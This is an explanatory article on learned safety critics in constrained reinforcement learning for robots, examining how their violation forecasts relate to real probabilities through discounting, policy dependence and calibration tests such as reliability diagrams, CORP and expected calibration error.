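# How well learned cost critics forecast rare safety violations

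## Safety critics in constrained reinforcement learning

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely a machine is to break a safety rule in the future, given its current situation and the action it is about to take. Researchers use safety critics in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, and apply them mostly to robots. For example, a critic might output 0.08 before a robot arm pushes a plug into a socket. Depending on that number, the control software carries out the push, replaces it with a safer action or hands control to a separate recovery routine.

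This kind of output is a probability forecast of a rare event, like a tornado forecast. Meteorologists have spent well over a century studying how to tell good forecasts of rare events from bad ones, a subject they call forecast verification. People who build safety critics have mostly judged them instead by counting how often the robot crashes. Crash counts matter more in the end, but they depend on the rest of the system as well as the quality of the forecast.

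### The constrained problem

The agent is the program that learns. At each step it is in some state s, which for a robot arm might be the joint positions plus a camera image, and it takes an action a. It chooses actions using its policy π, which is now usually a neural network with some randomness in its choices. Each action brings a new state and a reward r, a number that measures progress on the task. The agent tries to collect a large return, which is the sum of the rewards over a run, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γ^k. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count less.

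Safety enters as a second signal, the cost c. For a safety critic the cost is binary: 1 when a violation occurs (an event the safety constraint forbids, such as a collision or a fall) and 0 otherwise. States, actions, rewards, costs and a cost limit d together make up a constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, give the objective in its standard form:

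maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Here R is the return, C is the total cost of a run, and E is the average over many runs. The formulation dates from the 1990s and is still commonly used. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeVLA, which applies this formulation to robot models that turn images and written instructions into movements, with a separate budget for each of several safety costs.

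The limit d applies to an average, E[C]. Suppose every run stops at its first violation, so that C, without discounting, is either 0 or 1. Then E[C] is the share of runs that end in a violation, and d = 0.01 tolerates one such run in a hundred. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to this tolerance and requires a probability of zero for catastrophic failures. Anyone who accepts a limit above zero needs accurate estimates of the probability of a violation.

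### How a critic learns from its own later estimates

In reinforcement learning, a critic is a function Q(s, a) that predicts the total future reward or cost if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. PPO-Lagrangian, a common baseline method, learns one predictor for reward and another for cost, as *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes. The predictor of future cost is called the cost critic.

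One could train a cost critic by averaging the costs of rollouts (runs of the policy from a given state), but this takes a great many of them. Temporal-difference learning needs fewer. After a single step, the training program moves the critic's estimate for the old state and action towards a target, which is the cost just observed plus the critic's estimate for the new state and the next action. The target uses slightly more information than the old estimate because it includes an observed cost.

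For a safety critic the target takes this form:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. If the present state is a violation, c = 1, the second term vanishes and Q is 1. The future drops out because the run ends there. If c = 0, Q is the average of the next estimates, multiplied by γ. As long as the estimates start between 0 and 1, the targets stay there too.

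An example shows how the signal passes between states. A robot arm moves a cup near the edge of a table (state A), the cup tips over the edge (B), and it breaks on the floor (C), which is the violation. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and all estimates start at 0. The training program replays this run several times, updating the estimates for A, B and C in that order each time.

| Pass | A: near the edge | B: tipping | C: broken |
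|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Each pass carries the effect of the breakage back one state. Now suppose that the arm catches the tipping cup half the time and those runs end safely. B's estimate settles at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and A's at 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. A never gets its own cost label, so its estimate comes entirely from B's, and any error at B passes to A multiplied by 0.9.

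Real systems replace the table with a neural network and train it in small steps to reduce the squared difference between estimate and target. They take the next-step estimate from a delayed copy of the network, called the target network, so that the target does not shift with every update.

### Where the idea comes from

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, defined the risk of a state as the probability that a run from it, under a given policy, ends in an error state. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a deep network to estimate this probability, using the equation above. Their method, Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL), has two phases. The agent first practises in a setting where failures do little harm, and the critic learns from labels that mark each state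 as safe or unsafe. The agent then moves to a harder task, where the critic restrains it.

A safety critic's forecast depends on which policy the agent is assumed to follow. Training data include the agent's early, nearly random behaviour, where a careful action followed by reckless ones would look dangerous, and the critic would become too pessimistic. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on runs of the policy it already restrains, so its forecasts partly reflect its own effect on the agent's behaviour.

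### Three uses of the number

A safety critic can serve as a penalty during training. A Lagrangian objective replaces the hard limit on cost with a penalty: the agent maximises return minus λ times cost, where λ ≥ 0. The training program raises λ while average cost exceeds the limit d and lowers it when cost falls below d. SQRL bases its penalty on the gap between the critic's output and a chosen risk threshold ε. These penalties influence what the policy learns but do not block unsafe actions when the agent acts. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also argues that reward and safety then push the same network in opposite directions. A small fixed weight on safety permits violations, a large one makes the policy overly cautious, and adjusting the weight automatically makes the optimisation unstable.

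The critic can also work as a safety filter, which blocks or replaces an action when the critic's output passes a threshold. SQRL's filter draws several candidate actions from the policy, discards those with outputs above ε, and chooses among the rest. If none remain, it takes the action with the lowest output. In a simulated world with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, an agent with ε = 0.05 took the longer route around the pits, while one with ε = 0.2 went straight between them. The agent fell in about 1% of the time while learning this task. A simulated four-legged robot fell around 5% of the time, and an agent without the critic fell about three times as often. On a third task, turning a cube in a robot hand, the filtered agent dropped the cube least but performed the task less well than the unrestrained agent.

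Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that a filtered policy keeps its failure probability under ε. The proof's first assumption is that the critic's estimate equals the true failure probability. They say this assumption is only for the analysis, but it means the guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy, which is what a forecaster would want to check.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses the critic's output to switch between two policies. The task policy optimizes only reward. When the critic's output for its proposed action exceeds a threshold ε, a recovery policy trained only to lower that output takes over. This achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method on six simulated tasks, and 3 times as many on a physical surgical robot.

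Most of the rival methods in the comparison, including penalties and filters, used the same safety critic with the same pre-training and differed mainly in how they used its output. Violations can therefore differ greatly even when the critic is built and pre-trained the same way. Thananjeyan and colleagues also found that in most tasks the recovery policy was already active when violations occurred, which means the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation.

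Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite experiment in *Failure-Aware RL*. They replaced their recovery system's critic, which simulates a few steps ahead, with the simpler one from Recovery RL, and kept the rest of the system the same. In a simulated ball-kicking task, this raised the number of episodes with a failure over a million training steps from about 879 to 1,687. On three other tasks the increase was between 14% and 32%, and the smallest increase was well within the variation between runs. The choice of critic therefore affects how often failures occur, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

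*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, October 2026) still uses the same equation, on a real robot arm that learns to plug in a USB connector without touching forbidden parts of a motherboard or pressing too hard. Its critic outputs a risk estimate and a measure of how little data supports that estimate, and either number can trigger the recovery policy. Over a three-hour training session, the arm averaged 15 unsafe events, against 35 with an SQRL-style critic and the same recovery policy. Final task success was 83% against 68%. When Shithil and Liu switched off the trigger for thin data and left only the risk estimate, unsafe events rose to 32. Most of the reduction in unsafe events therefore came from triggering recovery when data was thin, and little came from a better risk estimate.

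SEVI sets its risk trigger at 0.65 on the USB task. If the critic's output is read as a probability, the arm goes ahead with an action that has a 60% chance of a violation, provided the critic has enough data behind its forecast. Nobody would choose to tolerate that much risk. Shithil and Liu picked the threshold because it separated safe from unsafe cases well in a test set of 50 successful and 50 failed runs, which is a sensible way to set a threshold for a danger score, but not for a probability.

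### Why violations are scarce in the training data

A safety critic learns from examples of violations, which the rest of the system is designed to prevent. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) describe this dilemma in *MESA*: the agent becomes less safe during training if it produces more unsafe behaviour to learn caution. Examples can also be scarce. If one run in a hundred ends in a violation and a run lasts 300 steps, as in SEVI's simulated tasks, about one step in 30,000 has a cost of 1.

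Labelling can make unsafe examples even scarcer. A human supervisor or a monitor often stops the run at the first unsafe moment, so a whole bad run yields a single label. When Gelo and colleagues trained a critic for highway driving on such labels, its output stayed near zero even in states dangerously close to other cars. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* that failures also become rarer as the policy improves. Recent data then become almost entirely safe, and the critic can forget the failures it once learned to recognise.

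Researchers usually deal with the shortage of violations by collecting them on purpose. For Recovery RL's navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues steered the agent towards the nearest obstacle. For a task of pulling one block from a group, they supplied 20,000 recorded steps, though 1,000 were enough for good performance. Li and colleagues had human operators guide a real robot arm into likely failures. Ju and colleagues store unsafe examples separately and fill a fixed proportion of every training batch with them.

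These techniques help a critic recognise danger, but they also change the base rate, the share of cases in which a violation occurs. A critic trained on batches in which half the cases are unsafe will overstate danger wherever the real share is lower, unless someone corrects for the sampling. Ju and colleagues credit their separate store with helping to maintain calibration (the agreement between forecast probabilities and how often the event happens), but it could easily make calibration in this sense worse. SEVI distorts low forecasts in a different way. Its training targets never go below 0.01, so they do not train the critic to distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in ten thousand.

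### The critic as a forecaster

Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that with γ = 1 and runs that end at the first violation, the equation's solution is the probability that a violation will ever occur. With γ below 1, that probability is discounted so that later violations count for less. Ju and colleagues train their critic without the recursion, directly on whether the robot stays up for the next H steps, so its output is the probability of staying safe over those steps. In each case, rollouts can show whether the predicted event happens.

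Some safety critics predict the worst future value of a harm measure instead of a probability. In FAITH, Zhang and colleagues' system for keeping a simulated walking humanoid out of protected areas, the critic predicts how deep any part of the body will intrude at worst. The sign of its output marks an action as safe or unsafe. The humanoid stays out of protected areas in 99.95% of runs with FAITH's filter, against 80.37% without it. Zhang and colleagues call this a safety critic, but here it is called a "hazard critic" to distinguish it from critics that output a probability.

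Researchers have tested critics directly as predictors. Shithil and Liu report that on the USB task SEVI flagged 82% of unsafe runs under familiar conditions, but only 57% after they added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables. The SQRL-style critic flagged 58% and 51%, respectively. They also report calibration figures, but these are for the critic's uncertainty estimates.

A meteorologist evaluating a safety critic would first ask whether its output refers to a violation at any time or within H steps, and under which policy. The next check is calibration, which is whether violations follow about 5% of the time when the critic outputs 0.05. Discrimination is whether actions that lead to a violation get higher outputs than actions that do not. A critic that outputs the base rate everywhere is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones, while one that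 outputs 0.9 for every dangerous action and 0.6 for every safe one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. Usefulness depends on whether an agent that acts on the forecast has fewer violations than one that ignores it, and on how many harmless actions it gives up.

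## What event the critic's number describes

Nobody can check a forecast of a 10% chance of a tornado unless it names an area and a period. A safety critic's forecast likewise needs a time horizon and a policy. Papers on safe reinforcement learning often give these details only in the training equation, and use words such as "risk" and "safety value" for quantities that can differ by a factor of ten or more.

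### Four quantities

Suppose a mobile robot touches a wall at steps 10, 11 and 12 of a 50-step run and at worst goes 2 cm past the permitted line. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, four common definitions give this run four different values.

| Quantity | What it records | Value for this run |
|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted cost | Every violation, weighted by γ^t | 2.69 |
| Discounted violation probability | The first violation only, weighted by γ^t | 0.90 |
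| Violation probability within 50 steps | Whether any violation occurs | 1 |
| Worst-case margin | The highest value of a harm measure | +2 cm |

A critic trained on any of these targets predicts the average over many runs. The expected discounted cost counts repeated violations, so it can exceed 1 and is not a probability. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses the fact that the probability of at least one violation is never higher than the expected number of violations. A limit on the expected number therefore also limits the probability, but it can be far too strict. For example, if a robot scrapes along the wall for 50 steps in one run out of a hundred, the expected number of violations is 0.5, but the probability of at least one is 0.01.

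This inequality applies to the plain count. Discounting can push the count below the probability, and a limit on the count then no longer guarantees the same limit on the probability. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also note that a well-chosen cost can make a limit on total cost imply a limit on the violation probability, but that the two constraints are not equivalent. Their method can work with the probability directly, by running the policy many times and counting the share of runs that stay safe throughout.

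Few methods do this, which Wachi and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the problem. One reason is that a fixed horizon does not fit the usual way of training a critic. The chance of a violation within 50 steps depends on the chance within 49 steps from the next state, and so on, so the critic needs a separate estimate for each number of steps remaining. With a discount factor, the critic can use the same function for the current state and the next.

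Hazard critics predict the worst-case margin. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a given policy, and the size of a negative value shows how much room the agent keeps. This works well if each action has one fixed outcome. If outcomes are random, a critic trained by squared error on the worst value in each run learns the average of those values, which can be negative even when some runs end in a violation. For example, if a robot stays 5 cm clear of a wall in 99% of runs and goes 10 cm too far in the other 1%, the average is −4.85 cm. The critic therefore marks the action as safe, and its output doesn't show the 1% chance of a collision.

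Discounting distorts hazard critics too. Chen and colleagues describe the usual training equation, in which ℓ is the present harm value and V′ is the critic's value at the next state:

V = (1 − γ)ℓ + γ max(ℓ, V′)

If a robot's harm value stays at −1 until an inevitable crash, when it jumps to 0.5, then with γ = 0.99 the exact solution n steps before the crash is −1 + 1.5 × 0.99^n. This is negative when n is 41 or more, so even a perfectly trained critic marks the robot as safe 41 steps before the crash. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that discounting can shift FAITH's values away from the true worst case. Chen and colleagues reduce the problem by training on the worst harm over a random stretch of the run. In their main setting, these stretches average 100 steps before they apply a cap on length.

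Their data also show that a forecast about the whole future is hard to check because every rollout has to stop. Chen and colleagues assume that a robot that ends a run in a safe state will stay safe, and they warn that labels made this way can be biased.

### A constant chance of violation

The effect of discounting on a safety critic is easiest to see in an artificial case. Suppose a robot has the same chance of a violation, h = 0.001, at every step, and each run ends at the first violation. An exactly learned critic then satisfies

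Q = h + (1 − h)γQ

which gives

Q = h / (1 − γ(1 − h))

With γ = 0.99, this is 0.001 / 0.01099, or about 0.091 (0.090 if the present step is known to be safe). The chance of a violation within 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 0.63.

An engineer who compares this critic's forecasts with 1,000-step rollouts will find them too low by a factor of seven, because the rollouts measure a different event from the one the critic was trained to predict. The critic's output of 0.091 is already the exact solution of the training equation, so more data or a larger network would not help.

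The critic's number is the probability that a violation occurs before the run stops at random. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) interprets the discount factor as the probability that an episode continues. If a run has a 1% chance of stopping at random after every safe step, the probability of a violation before the stop is exactly 0.091. Such runs would last 100 steps on average if there were no violations, and the probability of a violation within a fixed 100 steps is similar, at 0.095. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same two readings for the value of reaching a safe region, as a reward that shrinks with the time taken or as an ordinary probability over a random horizon.

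A tester can evaluate a discounted critic fairly by labeling each rollout γ^t if its first violation comes at step t, and 0 if it has none. The average label should match the critic's forecast. The rollouts must be long enough that γ^t is negligible by the end, which takes several hundred steps for γ = 0.99.

A risk threshold means little without the discount factor. The last column of this table shows the real chance of a violation over 1,000 steps for a robot with a constant hazard whose critic outputs exactly 0.05.

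| γ | Average horizon (steps) | Exact output when h = 0.001 | Real 1,000-step risk at an output of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.0099 | 99% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.091 | 41% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.5% |

Srinivasan and colleagues discount SQRL's critic to limit how far back the failure signal travels. Thananjeyan and colleagues tune the discount factor and the threshold together. Tuning them together is reasonable if the aim is good performance, but the threshold then becomes a setting of the algorithm and no longer represents how much risk someone will accept.

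If the hazard is constant, the discounted output can be converted back into a probability, because the formula for Q gives h. Real hazards vary over time, and then no formula can recover the probability from the output alone. For example, a violation that is certain to happen in exactly 100 steps produces an output of 0.99^100, or about 0.37, which is the same output as a 37% chance of an immediate violation with no danger afterwards.

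### Which policy acts next

A forecast for one action also covers everything the agent does afterwards, so the same state and action can have different correct forecasts depending on which policy the agent follows next. For example, a delivery robot rolling towards a glass door might hit it in 30% of runs under a task policy that brakes late, in 2% if a recovery policy takes over when the risk is high, and in none with perfect braking.

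Recovery RL's critic, like SQRL's, learns from the restrained agent, in this case the task policy and the recovery policy together. If an engineer saw its low forecasts and removed the recovery policy as unnecessary, the forecasts would no longer apply.

FAITH's hazard critic scores each action as if the robot will behave as safely as possible afterwards. An action counts as unsafe only if nothing the robot could do next would keep it out of the protected area. A filter based on this critic interferes as little as possible, but it relies on the robot taking the escape route. During training, a second network, the backup actor, approximates the safest policy by learning to choose the actions with the least predicted harm.

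A tester has to run the backup actor, because a collision under the task policy does not prove that no safe route existed. If the backup actor avoids a collision, a safe route exists, but a collision could mean either that there was no safe route or that the backup actor failed to find one. Rollouts can therefore expose such a critic's false alarms more easily than its missed dangers.

Forecasts for a particular policy go out of date when the policy changes. In the constant-hazard example, suppose training makes the policy riskier and raises h from 0.0001 to 0.001. The correct output rises from about 0.0099 to 0.091, so a previously exact critic is now too low by a factor of about nine. SQRL's fine-tuning algorithm creates this problem because it keeps updating the policy on the new task while leaving the pre-trained critic unchanged.

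Outdated forecasts do not always hurt performance much. On their block-pulling task, Thananjeyan and colleagues stopped updating the critic and the recovery policy while the task policy kept learning. Performance fell much less than when they skipped pre-training the critic and the recovery policy. They measured successes and violations, not the accuracy of the forecasts, so the forecasts may still have become badly wrong in places that did not affect the result.

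FAITH's target does not depend on the task policy, so the target stays valid when that policy changes. The critic can still become less accurate about dangers that the robot no longer meets, so Zhang and colleagues, like Ju and colleagues, keep old unsafe experience for training. They also let the backup actor control the robot in some training runs, so that the critic learns from the actual results.

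### EigenSafe and the decay of safety

Setting γ to 1 removes the discounting, but an exact critic can then give every state the same value, so it cannot be used to compare them. In the constant-hazard example, the chance of staying safe for t steps is 0.999^t, which shrinks towards zero. A violation is therefore certain eventually, and the critic outputs 1 for every state and action. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) point out in *EigenSafe* that the chance of staying safe for ever is typically zero from every state in a random system, unless some policy can make it safe with certainty.

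EigenSafe is based on Z(t, x), the probability of still being safe t steps after starting in state x. This equals the average of Z(t − 1, x′) over the possible next states x′, with failed states counted as zero. The same averaging operation therefore turns the probabilities for t − 1 steps into those for t steps, whatever the value of t. With a finite number of states, this operation is multiplication by a matrix.

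Suppose a robot is either at the centre of a platform or near its edge. From the centre it stays there with probability 0.9 and drifts to the edge with probability 0.1. From the edge it returns to the centre with probability 0.5, stays with probability 0.4 and falls off with probability 0.1. The matrix is

| From | To centre | To edge |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Edge | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The edge row adds up to 0.9 because the remaining 0.1 is the chance of falling. Repeated multiplication by a matrix like this soon settles into a pattern in which every step shrinks all the values by the same factor. That factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, ρ, and the pattern is the matching eigenvector. In a system with infinitely many states, the pattern is a function φ(x), called an eigenfunction. For large t,

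Z(t, x) ≈ c φ(x) ρ^t

where c is a constant.

On the platform, ρ is about 0.985, and φ is 1 at the centre and 0.854 at the edge. After 100 steps, the robot is still on the platform with probability 0.235 if it started at the centre and 0.201 if it started at the edge. After 1,000 steps, both probabilities are below one in a million, but the probability from the edge is still 0.854 times the probability from the centre. The eigenvalue ρ describes how quickly safety decays under the policy as a whole, while the eigenfunction φ shows how safe states are relative to each other, which an undiscounted probability fails to do.

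Jang and colleagues learn both from data by training a network ψ(x, u), a version of φ that also takes the action u as input. For each recorded step, the first term of the loss is the squared difference between ψ at the next step (zero after a failure) and ρ times ψ at the current step. A network that outputs zero everywhere would make this term zero, so a second term pushes the largest value of ψ towards 1. The training needs no discount factor. It resembles power iteration, a standard way to find a matrix's largest eigenvalue by applying the matrix repeatedly and rescaling the result.

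The eigenfunction's value of 0.854 at the edge is a ratio between two chances of survival, not a probability. Doubling every value of φ would still satisfy the eigenvalue equation, so the second term of the loss sets the scale arbitrarily. Turning φ into a forecast requires a horizon t, the eigenvalue ρ and the constant c, which the method does not learn. The eigenvalue is closer to a probability because it is the chance that an agent which has survived for a long time also survives the next step. Jang and colleagues say they want a critic that is "well-calibrated" to the true safety probability. Their theory relates φ to that probability, but a forecaster could not check an output of 0.854 against the share of runs that stay safe.

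The theory also assumes that the system can move between any two parts of the safe set before it fails. Jang and colleagues argue that random noise makes this realistic for most robots. The assumption fits a walking robot well but their own hardware test less well, because the robot arm in that test picks up a bowl of almonds, pours them into a pan, and does not put them back.

The method still helped on that task. The arm's policy proposed 50 actions at a time, and the software carried out the one with the tenth-highest ψ. This was safer and succeeded more often than the unfiltered policy, and it also beat a policy trained only on successful demonstrations. Lower-ranked choices did worse, which suggests that ψ orders actions sensibly. The top-ranked action was an exception, which Jang and colleagues attribute to ψ being unreliable on unfamiliar actions. Each setting had only 20 trials. The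 filter needs only the order of the candidates, so these results support using ψ to rank actions but don't test its accuracy as a forecast.

### Correcting for the discount

In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to recover the probability itself. Their agent must minimise cost while keeping the probability of reaching a goal without entering an unsafe state at or above a given level. Discounting pulls every estimate towards zero. Because their critic predicts success, it underestimates the chance of success, which is a cautious error. Discounting makes a critic that predicts violations underestimate the danger instead.

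A successful run that takes T steps contributes γ^T to the discounted estimate. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and always takes 200 steps, the estimate with γ = 0.99 is 0.9 × 0.134, or 0.12. This is a valid lower bound on the true probability, but it is too low to show that the agent meets a 50% requirement.

The compensation factor is the average of γ^T over successful runs, which is 0.134 in this example. Dividing 0.12 by 0.134 gives back 0.9. Pan and colleagues train a separate network to predict this factor from each state, using only runs that reached the goal safely.

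Pan and colleagues tested the idea on FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent slips on ice and must avoid holes. They compared the true probability of reaching the goal safely with the discounted estimate, with and without the compensation factor. The corrected estimate was much less pessimistic and closer to the true probability. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a critic's output and the true probability of the event it is supposed to predict, but results from a toy grid are little evidence of how well the correction works on a robot. On larger simulated tasks, they measured cost and success instead, and found that the factor lowered the cost while the agent still reached its goal often enough.

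If the critic is exact, the discounted estimate is guaranteed to be a lower bound. Correcting it removes that guarantee, because the corrected estimate also depends on a second learned quantity and can be too high. If the network in the example predicted a factor of 0.10 instead of 0.134, the corrected probability would be 1.2.

The same correction could in principle work for violations. The factor would then be the average of γ^T over runs that end in a violation, and the network would have to learn it from the rarest runs in the data. Dividing by this factor would also give the chance that a violation ever happens, with no limit on time. In the constant-hazard example, the critic's output and the average of γ^T are both 0.091, so the result is 1. That is the correct chance of an eventual violation, but it isn't the risk over the next 1,000 steps.

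## Calibration and how many violations it takes to check it

A safety critic is calibrated if, for every value q that it outputs,

P(violation | forecast = q) = q

*A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of calibration back to weather forecasting and reproduces a 1920 table comparing 123 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were slightly too low. A single forecast could not have shown this, because a 45% chance is compatible with both rain and dry weather.

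For a critic with a discount factor below 1, the left-hand side becomes the average of the γ^t labels from the previous section. The examples below leave out discounting.

### Calibration, average rates and individual states

A calibrated critic must get more than the average violation rate right, but it doesn't have to be right in every state. Suppose a warehouse robot makes 90% of its decisions in open space and 10% near hazards.

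| Place | Real risk | Base-rate critic | Cancelling critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open space | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Near hazards | 0.091 | 0.01 | 0.046 |
| Average | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The base-rate critic is calibrated, but its forecasts are ten times too high in open space and nine times too low near hazards. A safety filter that used these forecasts with a threshold of 0.05 would never intervene.

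The cancelling critic's average forecast is also right, because its forecasts are too high in open space and too low near hazards, and these errors cancel out. It isn't calibrated, though, since 9.1% of the actions with a forecast of 0.046 end in a violation, and the same filter would let all of those actions through.

A calibration test can also miss errors that cancel among cases with the same forecast. For example, a critic that cannot tell a glass door from a reflection might output 0.05 for both. If the real risk is 0.09 for the door and 0.01 for the reflection, and the robot meets both equally often, 5% of cases end in a violation and the forecast is calibrated. In a building where the robot meets doors more often than reflections, the same critic would underestimate the risk. Calibration therefore depends on which situations the robot meets as well as on the critic, so a calibrated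 critic can become miscalibrated when the policy or the filter changes.

Some training methods make forecasts miscalibrated even if the network fits its targets perfectly. Shithil and Liu convert the targets for SEVI's critic to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and fit the network on that scale. Suppose an action causes an immediate violation 10% of the time and is otherwise completely safe. With targets limited to the range from 0.01 to 0.99, the log-odds are 4.6 in 10% of cases and −4.6 in the rest. Their average is −3.7, which converts back to a probability of 0.025, a quarter of the real risk. SEVI's loss also gives less weight to outlying targets than a plain average does, which would probably lower the output further.

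Ju and colleagues give an unsafe example less weight the further away its violation is. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, halving the weight of unsafe examples lowers the forecast for a real risk of 0.10 to 0.053. Their training batches also contain extra unsafe examples, which raise the forecast, and only a test can show which effect is larger.

Jang and colleagues go further and write that learned safety critics in general "are not calibrated to the actual safety probability". They argue that these critics learn substitutes for the probability, such as a worst-case margin. The argument is sound about what the critics are trained to predict, but it doesn't measure how far off they are.

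### Drawing a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots how often an event happened against the forecast. To draw one for a safety critic, a tester runs the policy whose violations the critic forecasts, picks a random moment in each episode and records the critic's output for the action the agent takes. The tester continues the rollout until a violation or the end of the forecast's horizon, then labels the case 1 if there was a violation and 0 if there wasn't. The tester sorts the cases into bins by forecast and plots a point for each bin, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of violations on the vertical axis. A calibrated critic's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Points above the diagonal mean the critic's forecasts are too low.

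A safety filter makes calibration harder to check because testers can't see what a blocked action would have done, so the diagram has no points above the filter's threshold. In a simulator, the tester can let one blocked action through and then switch the filter back on for the rest of the run. If the critic was trained on the agent with the filter on, these are the conditions its forecast applies to. On a real robot, each of these tests risks an accident.

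Ten equal-width bins work reasonably well for forecasts of rain but badly for forecasts of rare violations. If 99% of a critic's forecasts are below 0.1, they all fall into the lowest bin, and forecasts of 0.0001 and 0.09 are plotted as a single point. Silva Filho and colleagues also warn against plotting points at the centres of the bins. The centre of the lowest bin is 0.05, so if its forecasts average 0.001 and violations occur at that rate, the critic will appear to overestimate the risk fiftyfold.

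Bins with equal numbers of cases spread out the low forecasts but do not add violations. If 10,000 rollouts with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 are sorted into ten bins of 1,000, there will be about ten violations, and most of them will fall in the top bin if the critic is good. Several of the other bins will have none, and a bin of 1,000 cases without a violation is compatible with any rate up to about 3 in 1,000.

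The picture also depends on the number of bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted one summer's daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and got three drastically different diagrams.

### The CORP method

Dimitriadis and colleagues replace hand-picked bins with isotonic regression, which finds the best fit to the outcomes among curves that never fall as the forecast rises. They call their method CORP, for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and PAV-based. PAV is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, whose "violators" are neighbouring values in the wrong order, not safety violations.

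The algorithm sorts the cases by forecast and starts with each outcome, 0 or 1, as its own group. Whenever a group has a higher average than the next one, the algorithm merges the two and gives both their joint average. It stops when the averages no longer fall anywhere. Here it is applied to eight cases:

| Forecast | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
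| Violation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted rate | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

The violation at a forecast of 0.01 comes before three safe cases with higher forecasts, so the algorithm merges all four into a group with a rate of 0.25. A CORP diagram plots the fitted rate against the forecast. Each flat stretch is in effect a bin whose edges come from the data. For one of the Niamey forecasts, CORP merged all the values between 17% and 38%. It had rained only 12.5% of the time when the forecast was in that range.

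Dimitriadis and colleagues tested CORP on simulated forecasts, where they knew the true rates. It was more accurate than fixed bins and equal-count bins at every sample size they tried. But when forecasts can take any value, CORP's error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving the error takes eight times as much data.

CORP assumes that the real risk never falls as the forecast rises. This is reasonable for rain, but in unfamiliar situations a safety critic may give its highest forecasts to harmless actions and low ones to dangerous actions. CORP then merges these cases into a flat line, which shows that the critic fails to separate them but not that it ranks them in the wrong order.

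CORP also shows how far a curve could stray from the diagonal by chance if every forecast were correct. It draws new outcomes at random with the forecast probabilities, fits the curve again, and repeats this many times. The range that contains 90% of the fitted values at each forecast forms a consistency band around the diagonal. A curve outside the band is evidence of miscalibration. The alternative is a confidence band, which surrounds the fitted curve and shows how uncertain it is.

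When violations are rare, a critic can be badly wrong and still stay inside the band expected by chance. Suppose it predicts a 0.001 probability of violation in each of 1,000 independent cases. If the forecast is right, there will be zero to three violations about 98% of the time. If the real risk is three times as high, there will still be three or fewer about 65% of the time, so a test of this size would usually miss a threefold underestimate.

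### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, by averaging the gaps between forecast and outcome:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average forecast in bin b − share of violations in bin b|

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n is the total. A critic that always outputs zero puts every case in one bin with an average forecast of 0, so its ECE equals the base rate. If 1 case in 1,000 ends in a violation, that is 0.001, which looks excellent for a critic that never gives a warning.

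A critic that always outputs the base rate does even better, with an ECE of exactly 0. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) likewise notes that, for models that grade steps of reasoning, measures based on bins can give a good score to a predictor that collapses to a constant. The cancelling critic in the warehouse also scores 0 with ten equal-width bins, because both its forecasts fall in the lowest bin, where the average forecast matches the observed violation rate. With a separate bin for each forecast, its ECE is 0.009.

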